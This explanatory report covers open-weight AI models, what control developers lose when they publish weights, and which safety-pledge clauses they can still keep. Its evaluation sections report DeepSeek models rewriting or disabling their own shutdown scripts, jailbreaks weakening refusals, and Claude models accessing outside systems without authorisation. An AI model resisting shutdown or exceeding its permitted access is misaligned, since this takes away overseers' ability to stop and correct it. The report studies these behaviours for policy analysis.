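# Open-Weight AI Developers and Agreements on Deployment

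## What are open-weight models and deployment agreements?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training that make the model work, so that anyone can download them. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and offers access only through a service it controls. A deployment agreement is any pledge, code or joint commitment on how developers release, limit or withdraw their models, or on what people may use them for. Such agreements often call for continued action after release, whether monitoring for misuse, giving access to growing groups in steps (a staged release), or withdrawing a model that proves dangerous. A developer that has published a model's weights can do little of this for the copies that other people hold.

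### Weights, services and licences

A language model produces text through a very long calculation. Software cuts the input into short pieces called tokens, turns them into numbers and combines those numbers with the model's weights to estimate which token is likely to come next. It repeats this for every token of the answer. Training is the expensive search for weights that make the estimates good. After training, the weights are files that people can copy like any others. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 552 billion weights. Only 8 billion of them are used for each token of input and 16 billion for each token of output, according to DeepSeek (2026). At one byte per weight, the files would take up about 550 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive.

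Running a model means loading its weights onto a computer and feeding text through them. Some open-weight models need specialised hardware for this, while others are small enough for a personal device (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). DeepSeek's page for the October update of V4.1-Flash on Hugging Face, a site that distributes weights, gives two commands for running the model. The first installs vLLM, a program for running models, and the second starts the model. The user's questions then go to the user's own machine, so DeepSeek does not see them and cannot refuse them.

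When a model is offered as a service, the provider keeps it on its own computers and the customer sends it text over the internet, either on a chat page or through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program call another. Developers can offer the same model both as a service and as a download. Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that Amazon's customers can use its Ergo model through Bedrock, the company's paid service, or download the weights, run them on their own hardware and adapt them with their own data. The Chinese company Moonshot AI put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its API on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November, as Willison (2026) recorded that first day in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, so the model was in effect closed for those twelve days.

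A provider can also place filters and monitors between the customer and the model. These server-side safeguards run on the provider's computers, so they are not included when the weights are copied elsewhere. Built-in safeguards, such as training to refuse certain requests or gaps in the model's knowledge, are part of the weights and are copied with them. Server-side safeguards can make a large difference. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a test by Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with the filters on.

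Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller set of examples, which shifts the weights a little. Most fine-tuning is mundane. For example, the internet company Cloudflare published Clef, a fine-tuned open model that sorts inputs into categories (Brand and Lambert, 2026, *Latest open artifacts (#25)*). But fine-tuning can also remove trained-in refusals, and Hedlin writes that users can often do this easily. Anyone who changes a published model, by fine-tuning or otherwise, is a modifier. A "host" can be either a site that distributes weights, such as Hugging Face, which by its own count holds over three million public models (AIAIAI.FYI, *Open source*), or a company that runs open-weight models on its own machines for customers.

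Weights normally come with a licence, which sets the legal terms of use. DeepSeek chose the MIT License, a permissive software licence that lets companies download the model and use it commercially (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*). The American company Reflection released its Beam model under Apache 2.0, another permissive software licence. The Chinese company Z.ai wrote its own terms for GLM-5.3, which Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open models, lists as the "GLM-5.3 License". Brand and Lambert have the impression that licences are becoming "more bespoke and exclusionary". A strict licence gives the developer grounds to sue a user who breaks it, but it does not stop the files from running. Developers usually also publish a model card with the weights, describing the model's purpose, test results and known limits.

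### Open-weight and open-source

Lambert (2026) distinguishes open-weight models from open-source models in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. An open-source model also comes with its training data and code, so that others can replicate it or study how it came about. Lambert's examples of open source include OLMo from the research institute Ai2 and Pythia from the research group EleutherAI. Companies and journalists often call any downloadable model "open source".

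Very few models meet the stricter standard. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by the software organisation Mozilla, examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe asked for by the Open Source Initiative, the body behind the usual definition of open-source software. Some models fall in between, such as the chipmaker Nvidia's Nemotron models, for which it publishes most but not all of the data. Lambert follows the researcher Irene Solaiman in treating openness as a spectrum.

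The distinction between open-weight and fully open-source models makes only a limited difference to deployment agreements, because a developer cannot recall either kind after releasing it. Data and code help other people rebuild or examine a model, but the weights alone are enough to run and alter it.

### Who publishes weights

Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, as Hedlin observes, but large American companies publish weights too. The table lists nine developers and a leading open-weight model from each as of the start of December 2026. Several entries are based on the comparison Amazon (2026) published when it launched Ergo, and the date for Kimi K3.1 Pro comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). A date beginning with "by" means that the source already listed the model as open-weight on that day and the release came earlier.

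| Developer | Country | Leading open-weight model | Weights public | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | Raschka |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 10 September 2026, updated October | Franzen |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 | 4 September 2026 | Interconnects |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.8 | by 24 September 2026 | Hedlin |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Large 4 | by 1 December 2026 | Amazon |
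| Meta | US | Muse Spark Open | by 1 December 2026 | Amazon |
| OpenAI | US | gpt-oss | August 2025 | Lambert |
| Nvidia | US | Nemotron 3 Ultra | by 1 December 2026 | Amazon |
| Amazon | US | Ergo | 1 December 2026 | Amazon |

(Lambert's own timeline puts GLM-5.3 in August.) For OpenAI, open weights are a sideline, since its strongest models are closed.

The models in the table differ widely in capability. On DeepSWE, a set of software-engineering tasks, Amazon reports a score of 77.9% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 59.1% for Mistral Large 4 and 3.7% for Nemotron 3 Ultra. On the broader index that Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on 3 December, compared with 368 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model on public sale. Closed models had reached Kimi's level about three months earlier. The top open model also changes quickly. As recently as 20 October, Brand and Lambert could name MiMo-V2.6-Pro,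 from the phone maker Xiaomi, as the top open model in one widely used ranking.

Many developers of open-weight models are outside the nine, including Xiaomi and Reflection. Interconnects' index, which is only a selection, covers 817 models from 270 organisations. An agreement that all nine companies signed would still leave out most of the organisations that publish weights, although it would include many of the leading ones.

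### Three kinds of agreement

In a joint pledge, several developers make the same promises, usually convened by a government or an industry body. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The commitments did not specify how a company should decide whether to publish weights. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, by Ee and O'Brien, attributes this omission to real disagreement among the signatories. On 26 July Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices. In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments secured the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul.

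A company writes its safety policy alone and can rewrite it. The policy sets out which dangers the company tests for and which results would lead it to add safeguards or hold a model back. Some policies also name red lines, which are outcomes or capabilities the company treats as unacceptable. Anthropic published an early example, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Twelve companies published or updated such documents in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review commissioned by governments. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a twelve-page summary of its policy on systemic risk.

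Codes tied to law have more force because a regulator backs them. The main example is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the code spells out duties that are mandatory under the EU's AI Act, and a company can follow the code to show that it meets those duties. Bengio and colleagues say that most risk management is still voluntary, but that a few jurisdictions are starting to write parts of it into law.

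The categories overlap in practice. For example, each company that signed the Seoul pledge agreed to publish its own safety policy, so a joint promise ended up in documents that individual companies control.

### Unwilling and unable

Any agreement of this sort will have holdouts. An ordinary holdout keeps its weights on its own servers and either declines to sign or signs and doesn't comply. It could comply quickly if it chose to, by switching on a filter or taking the model off its service, so other parties can try to change its mind with arguments, public pressure, offers of money or threats of fines.

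A developer that has published weights may be unable to keep a deployment agreement even if it wants to. Suppose a pledge requires signatories to withdraw any model that turns out to give serious help with building a biological weapon. The developer can sign in good faith, delete the files from Hugging Face and shut down its own service, but every copy that someone has already downloaded will still run. Interconnects' index shows about 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3. Some of those are surely automated or repeated, so the figure is not a count of users, but any one downloaded copy can be used to make more. Pressure on the developer, such as a fine for failing to withdraw the model, might make it more careful about its next release but would not remove the copies already downloaded.

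This inability applies only to duties to be carried out after release, and only to copies the developer doesn't hold. On its own service, an open-weight developer has the same powers as any other provider. DeepSeek, which counts V4 among its open models, announced that from 14 September 2026 it would send every API request for V4-Pro to V4.1-Flash instead. API customers could not opt out of the change, but anyone who had already downloaded V4's weights could keep using them.

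A company that plans to publish a model's weights can still carry out duties that apply before release. It can test the model, delay it, train it differently or keep it closed. DeepSeek's December policy relies on this. ChinaTechNews reports that the company now requires separate approvals for its hosted service and for downloadable weights, so a model can pass for one and fail for the other. It will also compare each candidate with the strongest downloadable model available and with leading closed models. The comparison is relevant to marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. Moonshot took a different step with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It cut hacking data before it released the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Both measures were within the developer's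 power, though that does not show how well they work.

A developer loses the ability to withdraw its model on the day it publishes the weights. Until then, it can keep a promise to be able to withdraw the model by not publishing them. If it signs such a pledge and publishes anyway, it has chosen to make itself unable to keep the pledge, and it could have known this when it signed.

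## What control does a developer lose on release?

A developer can't withdraw copies of a model that others have downloaded. It also can't inspect the requests made to those copies, refuse them or trace them to an account. A company can do all of this when it offers a model as a service, because every request passes through computers that the company runs.

### Five properties of open models

Later work on this loss often starts from a position paper of February 2024. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, named five properties that distinguish large general-purpose models with widely available weights from closed ones:

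- Access is broader, because restrictions on who may have the weights are hard to enforce.
- Users can customise the model more deeply than a service would let them.
- They can run and adapt it on their own hardware, without sending data to the developer.
- The developer cannot rescind access.
- The developer cannot, by default, monitor or moderate use.

The paper's 25 authors, who included staff of Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, did not present this as an argument against open models. The same properties also bring benefits. A hospital can run a model on its own machines without sending patients' records to an outside company, though the developer cannot see that use either. For most kinds of misuse they surveyed, the authors found that existing studies did not clearly show how much risk open models added beyond that from closed models and ordinary tools such as web search.

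### The controls one by one

In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) repeats the five properties and places the loss of control at the point where the public can download the weights. Until then, a developer can update its filters, revoke access, monitor usage or shut the system down. Zhang writes that none of these interventions exist afterward, which is true of downloaded copies. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) had already described API access as the arrangement that lets a company enforce restrictions on users and apply safety filters. The table covers eight controls.

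| Control | On the developer's own service | For downloaded copies |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | The company asks for an account, a payment method or proof of identity, and can reserve a risky model for customers it has verified. | A download page can ask for a name, but any recipient can pass the files on. |
| Rate limits | The company caps how many requests an account may send in a given time, which slows automated abuse. | Only the speed of the user's hardware sets a cap. |
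| Input and output filters | Separate software screens requests before they reach the model and answers before they reach the customer. | The filters stay on the developer's computers. Whoever runs the copy decides whether to add others. |
| Misuse monitoring | Staff and software look for suspicious patterns across many requests and trace them to an account. | The developer sees no requests unless a company that runs the model for customers shares information. |
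| Account bans | The company closes the account of a customer who breaks its rules, though the customer may return under another name. | The user needs no account. |
| Fixes | The company changes the model or its filters once, and every customer gets the change. | The developer can publish a corrected version, which users may or may not install. |
| Staged access | The company admits a small group, looks for problems, and then admits more people or stops. | Public release is the last stage. The developer cannot go back to a smaller group. |
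| Withdrawal | The company switches the model off for everyone. | The developer can delete its own uploads, but existing copies keep working. |

A developer can try to check the identity of anyone who receives a model's weights. Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, but by March 2023 other people were sharing them over a peer-to-peer network. Kapoor and colleagues cite the case to show that weights released to some people may in effect be available to all. Staged access has the same weakness if an early stage gives out the weights. It is safer to have early testers use the model through a service and keep the weights private until the last stage.

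Fixes can fail without anyone noticing. When many applications run on a few open models, a flaw in one model reaches every application built on it, but a fix reaches only those whose operators install it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) makes this point, which carries some weight because Z.ai co-wrote the framework with Concordia AI. The framework also adds a control that the table leaves out, the labelling of AI-generated content. A provider can attach a watermark or metadata tag to its service's output. Someone running the weights at home can skip that step, and can also remove labelling that the developer built into the model.

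Tse and colleagues describe the change as a decentralisation of control, which is more exact than calling it a loss, because whoever runs a copy acquires most of the powers in the table's middle column. For instance, Nvidia offers one DeepSeek model as a trial service under Nvidia's own terms, according to its *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* documentation page, so Nvidia, rather than DeepSeek, can screen and ban that service's customers. On a private machine, only the user can apply the controls. This may help prevent accidents, but it does not protect against a user who intends harm.

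### Recall and monitoring

Bengio and colleagues accept that nobody can recall every copy of a published model. They still consider its removal from sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though motivated ones can find a copy elsewhere. Removal therefore has some value as a response to a dangerous release, but an agreement that counts it as withdrawal overstates what the developer has done.

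Tse and colleagues point out that a company can release a closed model's weights later, but cannot take them back once they are public. A developer that is unsure about a model can therefore keep both options by waiting, though it forgoes any good the weights would have done in the meantime.

Modified versions make recall harder still. Alibaba's Qwen family had 151,448 derivatives on Hugging Face, according to a 2026 count by the site quoted by Constellation Research, and users added roughly 180 to 210 more each day in the first seven months of the year. A separate Hugging Face table lists 134,553 derivatives of 271 original Qwen models, or about 500 per original. Some 94,000 of these are adapters, small add-on files that change a model's behaviour and need a copy of the original to work. Deleting the originals would inconvenience anyone who had an adapter but no copy. But about 29,000 of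 the derivatives are fine-tuned models and nearly 10,000 are compressed versions, and these normally contain a full set of weights, so they work without the original. These figures exclude versions that people kept private.

A developer's ability to monitor a released model depends a good deal on where the copy runs. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish between a user's own hardware, computers rented from a general cloud company, and platforms that specialise in running models. By default, the developer cannot see how the model is used in any of these settings. A specialised platform knows which models its customers are using, so the developer could arrange some monitoring with it. A copy on a user's own hardware has no such intermediary, so the developer will probably learn of misuse only if a victim, a researcher or the police find it.

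In 2025, NIST, the US government's standards agency, held three workshops on monitoring deployed AI systems, with more than 200 participants, and reviewed 87 papers. The resulting report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), lists the downstream effects of open-weight models among the barriers to monitoring. One participant called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". This is testimony from practitioners, and NIST did not try to measure how much misuse goes unseen. But the people who would have to do the monitoring describe the same difficulty that Kapoor and colleagues inferred from the nature of open-weight release.

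### DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without guardrails

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) roughly measures the effect of external safeguards on one open-weight model. DeepSeek released the model on 13 August 2026 and commissioned the evaluation, which Concordia published in late November. Concordia designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results. It says that the two companies agreed the fee in advance and that DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. DeepSeek's funding is a reason for some caution, although the results are not flattering to it.

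Concordia evaluated the model through an API, without access to its internals. Of the 36 evaluations in its report, 16 tested capabilities, 13 tested behaviour and 7 tested resistance to attack, according to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). The evaluations covered hacking, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia tested the model with and without additional guardrails, and compared it with its April predecessor and with Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It rated the model's dangerous capabilities below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas.

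*DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test that put the model in a work environment containing a script that would switch it off once a task was done. The press reported that the model rewrote the script in 40% of the relevant test cases without guardrails and 12% with them, and Concordia's own summary confirms these figures. In one run, the model changed the script to print a message saying the shutdown was suppressed, and kept working.

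Concordia also tested the model with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals, and adapted them to the model's responses. Safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the risk area. Guardrails improved resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

Faisal reports that in 80% of the shutdown runs without guardrails, the model showed signs of recognising a test, and Concordia itself advises caution in interpreting the benchmark for that reason. Faisal also notes that the public summary omits the number of cases, so readers cannot judge how precise the two shutdown percentages are. The jailbreak results are probably the better guide to what a developer loses on release, because they cover several kinds of harm and directly measure whether a determined user can get dangerous help.

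Another Chinese safety group, Fangcun AI, ran a shutdown test on a newer model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, but in only 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). Fangcun used DeepSeek's public API and a different set-up, so its 39% is not comparable with either of Concordia's figures. The drop to 2% suggests that explicit instructions can greatly reduce this behaviour. A provider that hosts the model can add such instructions to every conversation, but whoever runs a downloaded copy decides whether to include them.

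Concordia's test condition without guardrails represents a copy that someone runs exactly as DeepSeek published it, and a modified copy could behave worse. Modifiers can remove refusals cheaply, though safeguards that come from gaps in the training data may last longer. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on harmless data can also unintentionally weaken a model's safety training. Before Concordia published, DeepSeek had already announced that it would move its API customers to V4.1-Flash, so the weaknesses Concordia found in V4-Pro matter mainly for copies that DeepSeek does not run.

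### What still limits use

Large models are expensive to run. The largest version of Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion weights, which at one byte each would need about 2,400 gigabytes of memory, far more than any home computer has. A Hugging Face listing shows about 27,000 downloads for that version and 7.67 million for the version with 27 billion weights. Even allowing for automated and repeated downloads, most people who download a Qwen3.8 model almost certainly choose one they can run.

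Compressing a model reduces the hardware needed to run it, but usually also reduces its quality somewhat. LocalAI's *model gallery list* includes a heavily compressed Qwen model with 125 billion weights that takes up about 67 gigabytes on disk and needs about 38 gigabytes of memory, so it can run on a well-equipped desktop computer. People can also rent hardware by the hour, so cost deters hobbyists more than organised groups. Tse and colleagues conclude that, for the largest models, the danger of malicious use is concentrated among well-resourced actors, since running and fine-tuning these models takes computing power and expertise.

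Only one person needs the skill to remove a model's safeguards, which weakens skill as a barrier to misuse. Once that person uploads the altered model, others can download it and run it with ordinary software. They still need whatever skill the harmful act itself requires.

Many users stay on hosted services for convenience, even when the weights are free. Fangcun counted about 33.6 trillion tokens passing through V4.1-Flash on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many models, in the week after the October update. The provider handling each request, whether DeepSeek or another company running the same weights, could have filtered it. But hosted use is weak evidence of what the people of most concern to an agreement on misuse will do. Someone planning a crime has more reason than other users to take the trouble to run a private copy, because that is the only way to avoid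 being watched.

### Closed models also leak

Defenders of open weights reply that this comparison is too favourable to closed developers, whose models can also leak, be misused and undergo harmful fine-tuning. Bengio and colleagues warn that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, and that stolen weights would carry the risks of an open release, possibly without any of its precautions. The stolen model might also be more powerful than any the developer had chosen to publish. As of December 2025, they knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. Publishing weights therefore guarantees a loss of control that closed developers only risk.

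People already misuse AI models through developers' services. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still get around safeguards at a high rate, and that AI companies' own security analyses indicate that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in cyber operations. Monitoring can also be limited. A participant in the NIST workshops said that many organisations do not check whether people are using fine-tuned models to generate child sexual abuse material. This part of the reply is strong, because a developer that publishes its weights loses only as much protection as its controls were providing. If a company barely monitors its service, it loses little monitoring by publishing. But the companies that reported misuse were able to do so because they could see it, which also allowed them to close the accounts.

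Some closed developers also sell fine-tuning. The customer supplies examples, and the company trains an altered model on its own computers and lets the customer use it through the service. Bengio and colleagues list GPT-5 as a model available this way. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that customers can use such services to weaken a model's safety training, much as people who modify open-weight models do. But the company holds both the examples and the altered model, so it can inspect the examples before training, test the result and delete it. It can also stop offering fine-tuning if customers abuse it too much.

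## Which promises become impossible to keep after release?

Most clauses in the joint pledges that AI companies signed between 2023 and 2026 concern testing, reporting and internal oversight, nearly all of which a developer can do whether or not it publishes weights. A few require the developer to monitor, correct or stop a model already in use, which it cannot do for copies that other people have downloaded.

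### The four texts

The September 2023 version of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* contains eight promises, including red-teaming (having people attack a model to find dangerous behaviour), protecting weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and publishing a report on each major new model. The promises about particular models cover only those more powerful than the best model the company has already produced. If a company keeps its strongest model closed and publishes the weights of a weaker one, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, these promises would not cover the weaker model.

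The UK government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* on 21 May 2024, and more organisations joined later. Signatories agreed to assess risks before and during deployment and to define thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not bring its risks below those thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds and its own procedure for a model that crosses them.

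President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the president's term for AI in general.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: the company's own controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and a board committee.

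The newest of the four was signed on 9 November 2026. The Élysée calls it the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch government calls it the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch text lists nine national leaders and nine companies as signatories, with Mistral and Hugging Face among the companies.

The table sorts the main promises by whether a developer can keep them once other people hold the weights.

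| Promise | Pledge | Can an open-weight developer keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous capabilities before release | White House, Seoul | Yes |
| Set risk thresholds and hold back a model that exceeds them | Seoul | Yes, by not publishing |
| Protect unreleased weights | White House | Yes, until publication |
| Have an outside auditor and a board committee | Accord | Yes |
| Publish capabilities and limitations | White House, Paris | In altered form: the report describes the original model only |
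| Share information about incidents | White House, Paris | In altered form: the developer sees few incidents itself |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | White House | In altered form: the reports help the next version |
| Mark AI-generated images and sound | White House | In altered form: users can remove the marking |
| Monitor models during deployment | Accord | No, except by retesting its own copy |
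| Ensure that models do not hack other systems in unintended ways | Accord | No |
| Remedy problems found in use | Accord | No |
| Keep risks below the thresholds during deployment | Seoul | No, if "deployment" includes downloaded copies |
| Shut down model operations within the developer's control | Paris | Yes, because downloaded copies are outside its control |

### Promises about work done before release

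The red-teaming clause of 2023 covers biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, the use of tools to control physical systems, and a model's capacity to copy itself. A developer can test for all of these before publishing a model's weights. It has more reason than a closed developer to test well, because it cannot correct a mistake after release.

An open-weight developer can also keep the Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model, but doing so is more demanding than it is for a closed developer. A company may take its safeguards into account when it decides whether a risk is tolerable. If the main safeguard is a filter on the company's servers, or a rule that only vetted laboratories get access, a model can be acceptable as a service but not as a download. An honest assessment of whether to release the weights has to leave such safeguards out, even though a gain like the one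 Concordia AI measured when it added guardrails to DeepSeek V4 Pro could easily determine whether a model passes.

The 2023 clause on weight security is easy to keep because it covers only "proprietary and unreleased model weights". Companies promised to treat these weights as core intellectual property, limit access to staff who need it, and watch for insiders who might steal them. The stated aim is to reduce the risk of "unsanctioned release", which does not include a company's decision to publish its own weights. A company can therefore keep the promise by protecting the weights until it releases them.

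Audits and board oversight, the third and fourth layers of the Accord, work at any company, but a clean audit covers less at an open-weight developer than at a closed one. An auditor judges whether the company's controls work, and an open-weight developer has almost no controls over downloaded copies.

### Promises that survive in a weaker form

Signatories in 2023 agreed to work towards sharing information about emerging dangers and attempts to get around safeguards. In Paris they recognised the value of exchanging timely reports of serious cyber incidents and incidents in which people lose control of an AI system. A closed developer can draw such reports from its own logs, but an open-weight developer has logs only for the service it runs itself, so it may have little to report even if it shares everything it learns.

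Rewards for outside researchers may work better at finding flaws when a model's weights are open. A researcher with the weights can test the model for as long as the hardware allows and examine its internal workings, with no risk that the company will close the account. The 2023 clause requires companies only to encourage people to find and report weaknesses, so an open-weight developer can satisfy it completely. But such schemes are usually meant to get flaws fixed before criminals find them, and the developer can do that only for users who install the corrected version.

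Public reports on a model also become less effective after its weights are released. The 2023 promise includes a description of the model's "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". A closed developer can enforce those limits by refusing requests or closing accounts, but for someone running a private copy they are only advice, possibly supported by a licence. The report also describes the model as released, and later fine-tuning can add abilities that the report does not list.

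The promise to mark AI-generated content matters less for the models in this dispute, because it covers only audio and visual material and most leading open-weight models mainly write text. For image and sound generators, companies agreed to build tools that let people check whether a particular company's system made a picture or recording, but users can defeat tools that rely on a watermark by removing it.

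### Promises that fail

Under the Accord, as Mascellino describes it, companies monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment. An open-weight developer can do only part of this monitoring after release. It can retest its own copy with new tools, and any new ability it finds will also be present in every other unmodified copy, because they all have the same weights. But it cannot observe what the released copies are doing, and it cannot test fine-tuned versions that people keep private.

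The companies also agreed to ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. Closed developers have not managed this either. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents of their own. Those companies could find out what had happened and stop the tests. If a downloaded copy of a Meta or Nvidia model did the same while running on someone else's computer, the company might never find out, and could not stop the model even if it did.

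Two layers of the Accord call for someone to make sure the company fixes the problems it finds. A closed developer can fix a problem by changing the model or its filters. An open-weight developer can fix its own service and the next release, but the problem remains in every older copy that people still run.

The pledges themselves contain few limits on who may use a model. A company usually adopts such limits in its safety policy, when it names restricted access as the measure that makes a dangerous model tolerable. It then cannot publish the model's weights without abandoning that measure.

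In the Paris text, developers promise a means of stopping their models, but only for operations "within their control", which include training runs and internal use. Mistral can keep this promise because it can halt a training run or switch off its own service. Copies of Mistral Large 4 on customers' machines are outside its control, so the clause does not require Mistral to withdraw them. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, describes the companies as "promising shutdown mechanisms", which a reader could easily take to mean more than Mistral agreed to. A separate clause covers the removal of safeguards, including by abliteration, which edits a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests. Developers acknowledge that risk and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open-weight development, but they do not promise any particular step.

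### A dangerous capability found after three months

Suppose two companies release equally capable models on the same day, one as a service and the other as a download. Before release, each company tested its model's hacking ability and found it below the threshold in its safety policy. Three months later, a university group shows that either model, connected to ordinary security tools, can break into a typical hospital network without human help. Both companies' policies class that ability as intolerable. The Seoul commitments require them to assess the new evidence, follow the procedure they wrote for such a case, and continue deployment only if they can bring the risk back below the threshold.

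The closed developer repeats the experiment on its own machines. Within hours it can block requests that resemble the attack, restrict the model to customers it has verified, or switch it off. It can then search its logs for anyone who discovered the attack earlier, close those accounts and warn likely victims. After that it retrains the model, tests it again and decides whether to restore access. Its filters may be imperfect and its logs incomplete, but each step reduces the danger from the model it released.

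The open-weight developer can repeat the experiment just as quickly and take all the same steps on its own service. It can also delete its download page, ask Hugging Face to remove other copies, publish a safer version and hold back its next model. But none of this affects anyone who already has the weights. Judging by the download count for GLM-5.3, a great many people could have them within three months. The developer also has no logs for those copies, so it cannot tell the hospitals whether anyone has used the method yet.

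Even warning people is harder for an open-weight developer. A closed developer can block the method before announcing it, but an open-weight developer that warns the hospitals publicly also tells everyone who holds the weights what they can do with them. The Seoul commitments allow a company to keep details from the public if disclosure would increase the risk, and to share them with its home government instead. The open-weight developer's most useful option may be to warn hospitals and software makers privately and give them a few weeks to repair their systems, provided the university group agrees to wait.

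Whether the company has broken its promise depends on what "deploy" means. If a company deploys a model once, on release day, this one kept its word, because it assessed the model honestly and released it below the threshold. If deployment lasts as long as people use the model, the company has been in breach since the discovery and can do nothing to end the breach. The first reading makes assessing risks during deployment nearly pointless for open weights, since a bad result would change nothing about the copies in circulation. The second is harsher but fits the purpose of the pledge better. A developer that accepted it would set a stricter threshold for publishing weights than for offering a hosted service, to allow for abilities that its tests had missed.

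### The proposals of 30 November 2026

At the end of November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proposals for slowing or limiting AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on the use of AI to improve AI, and measures to pace the frontier. The speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, which draws on a Reuters report. Anthropic experimentally adopted its own 14-day wait. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how intelligent AI systems may become, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.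 Lotz's account of the two essays mentions no separate rule for open weights.

Anthropic adopted a clause under which, for 14 days after a model finishes training, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable (quoted in full in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). An open-weight developer could make the same promise about its own research. But if it published the weights on the first day, every other laboratory could begin such research at once, for example by having the model write training code or produce examples for a new model to learn from. To respect the purpose of the wait, the developer would have to delay publication until the 14 days were over.

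It could do that. The developer would lose some attention and customers during the delay, and 60 to 90 days is a long time in a market where Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro only twelve days after offering it as a service. A law based on the proposal would need to specify whether publishing during the wait counts as using the model for research, because a rule that covered only the developer's own laboratory would not prevent such publication.

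Häggström considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short and supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude might come between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days total 360 to 540. Even the longer waits gain that time only if no one else can use each model for research while its developer waits. When the wait ends, a closed developer can still extend it if an evaluator finds something alarming, and can keep refusing outside customers who want the model for AI research, but an open-weight developer can do neither once it has published the weights.

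For now, the wait might seldom apply to open-weight models. Anthropic's version covers models that advance the frontier, and Raschka's comparison puts the best open-weight model about three months behind the best closed one. By the time an open-weight model matched a closed one, the closed model would normally have completed a wait of 60 to 90 days. That could change if an open-weight developer took the lead or if the wait were longer than the gap.

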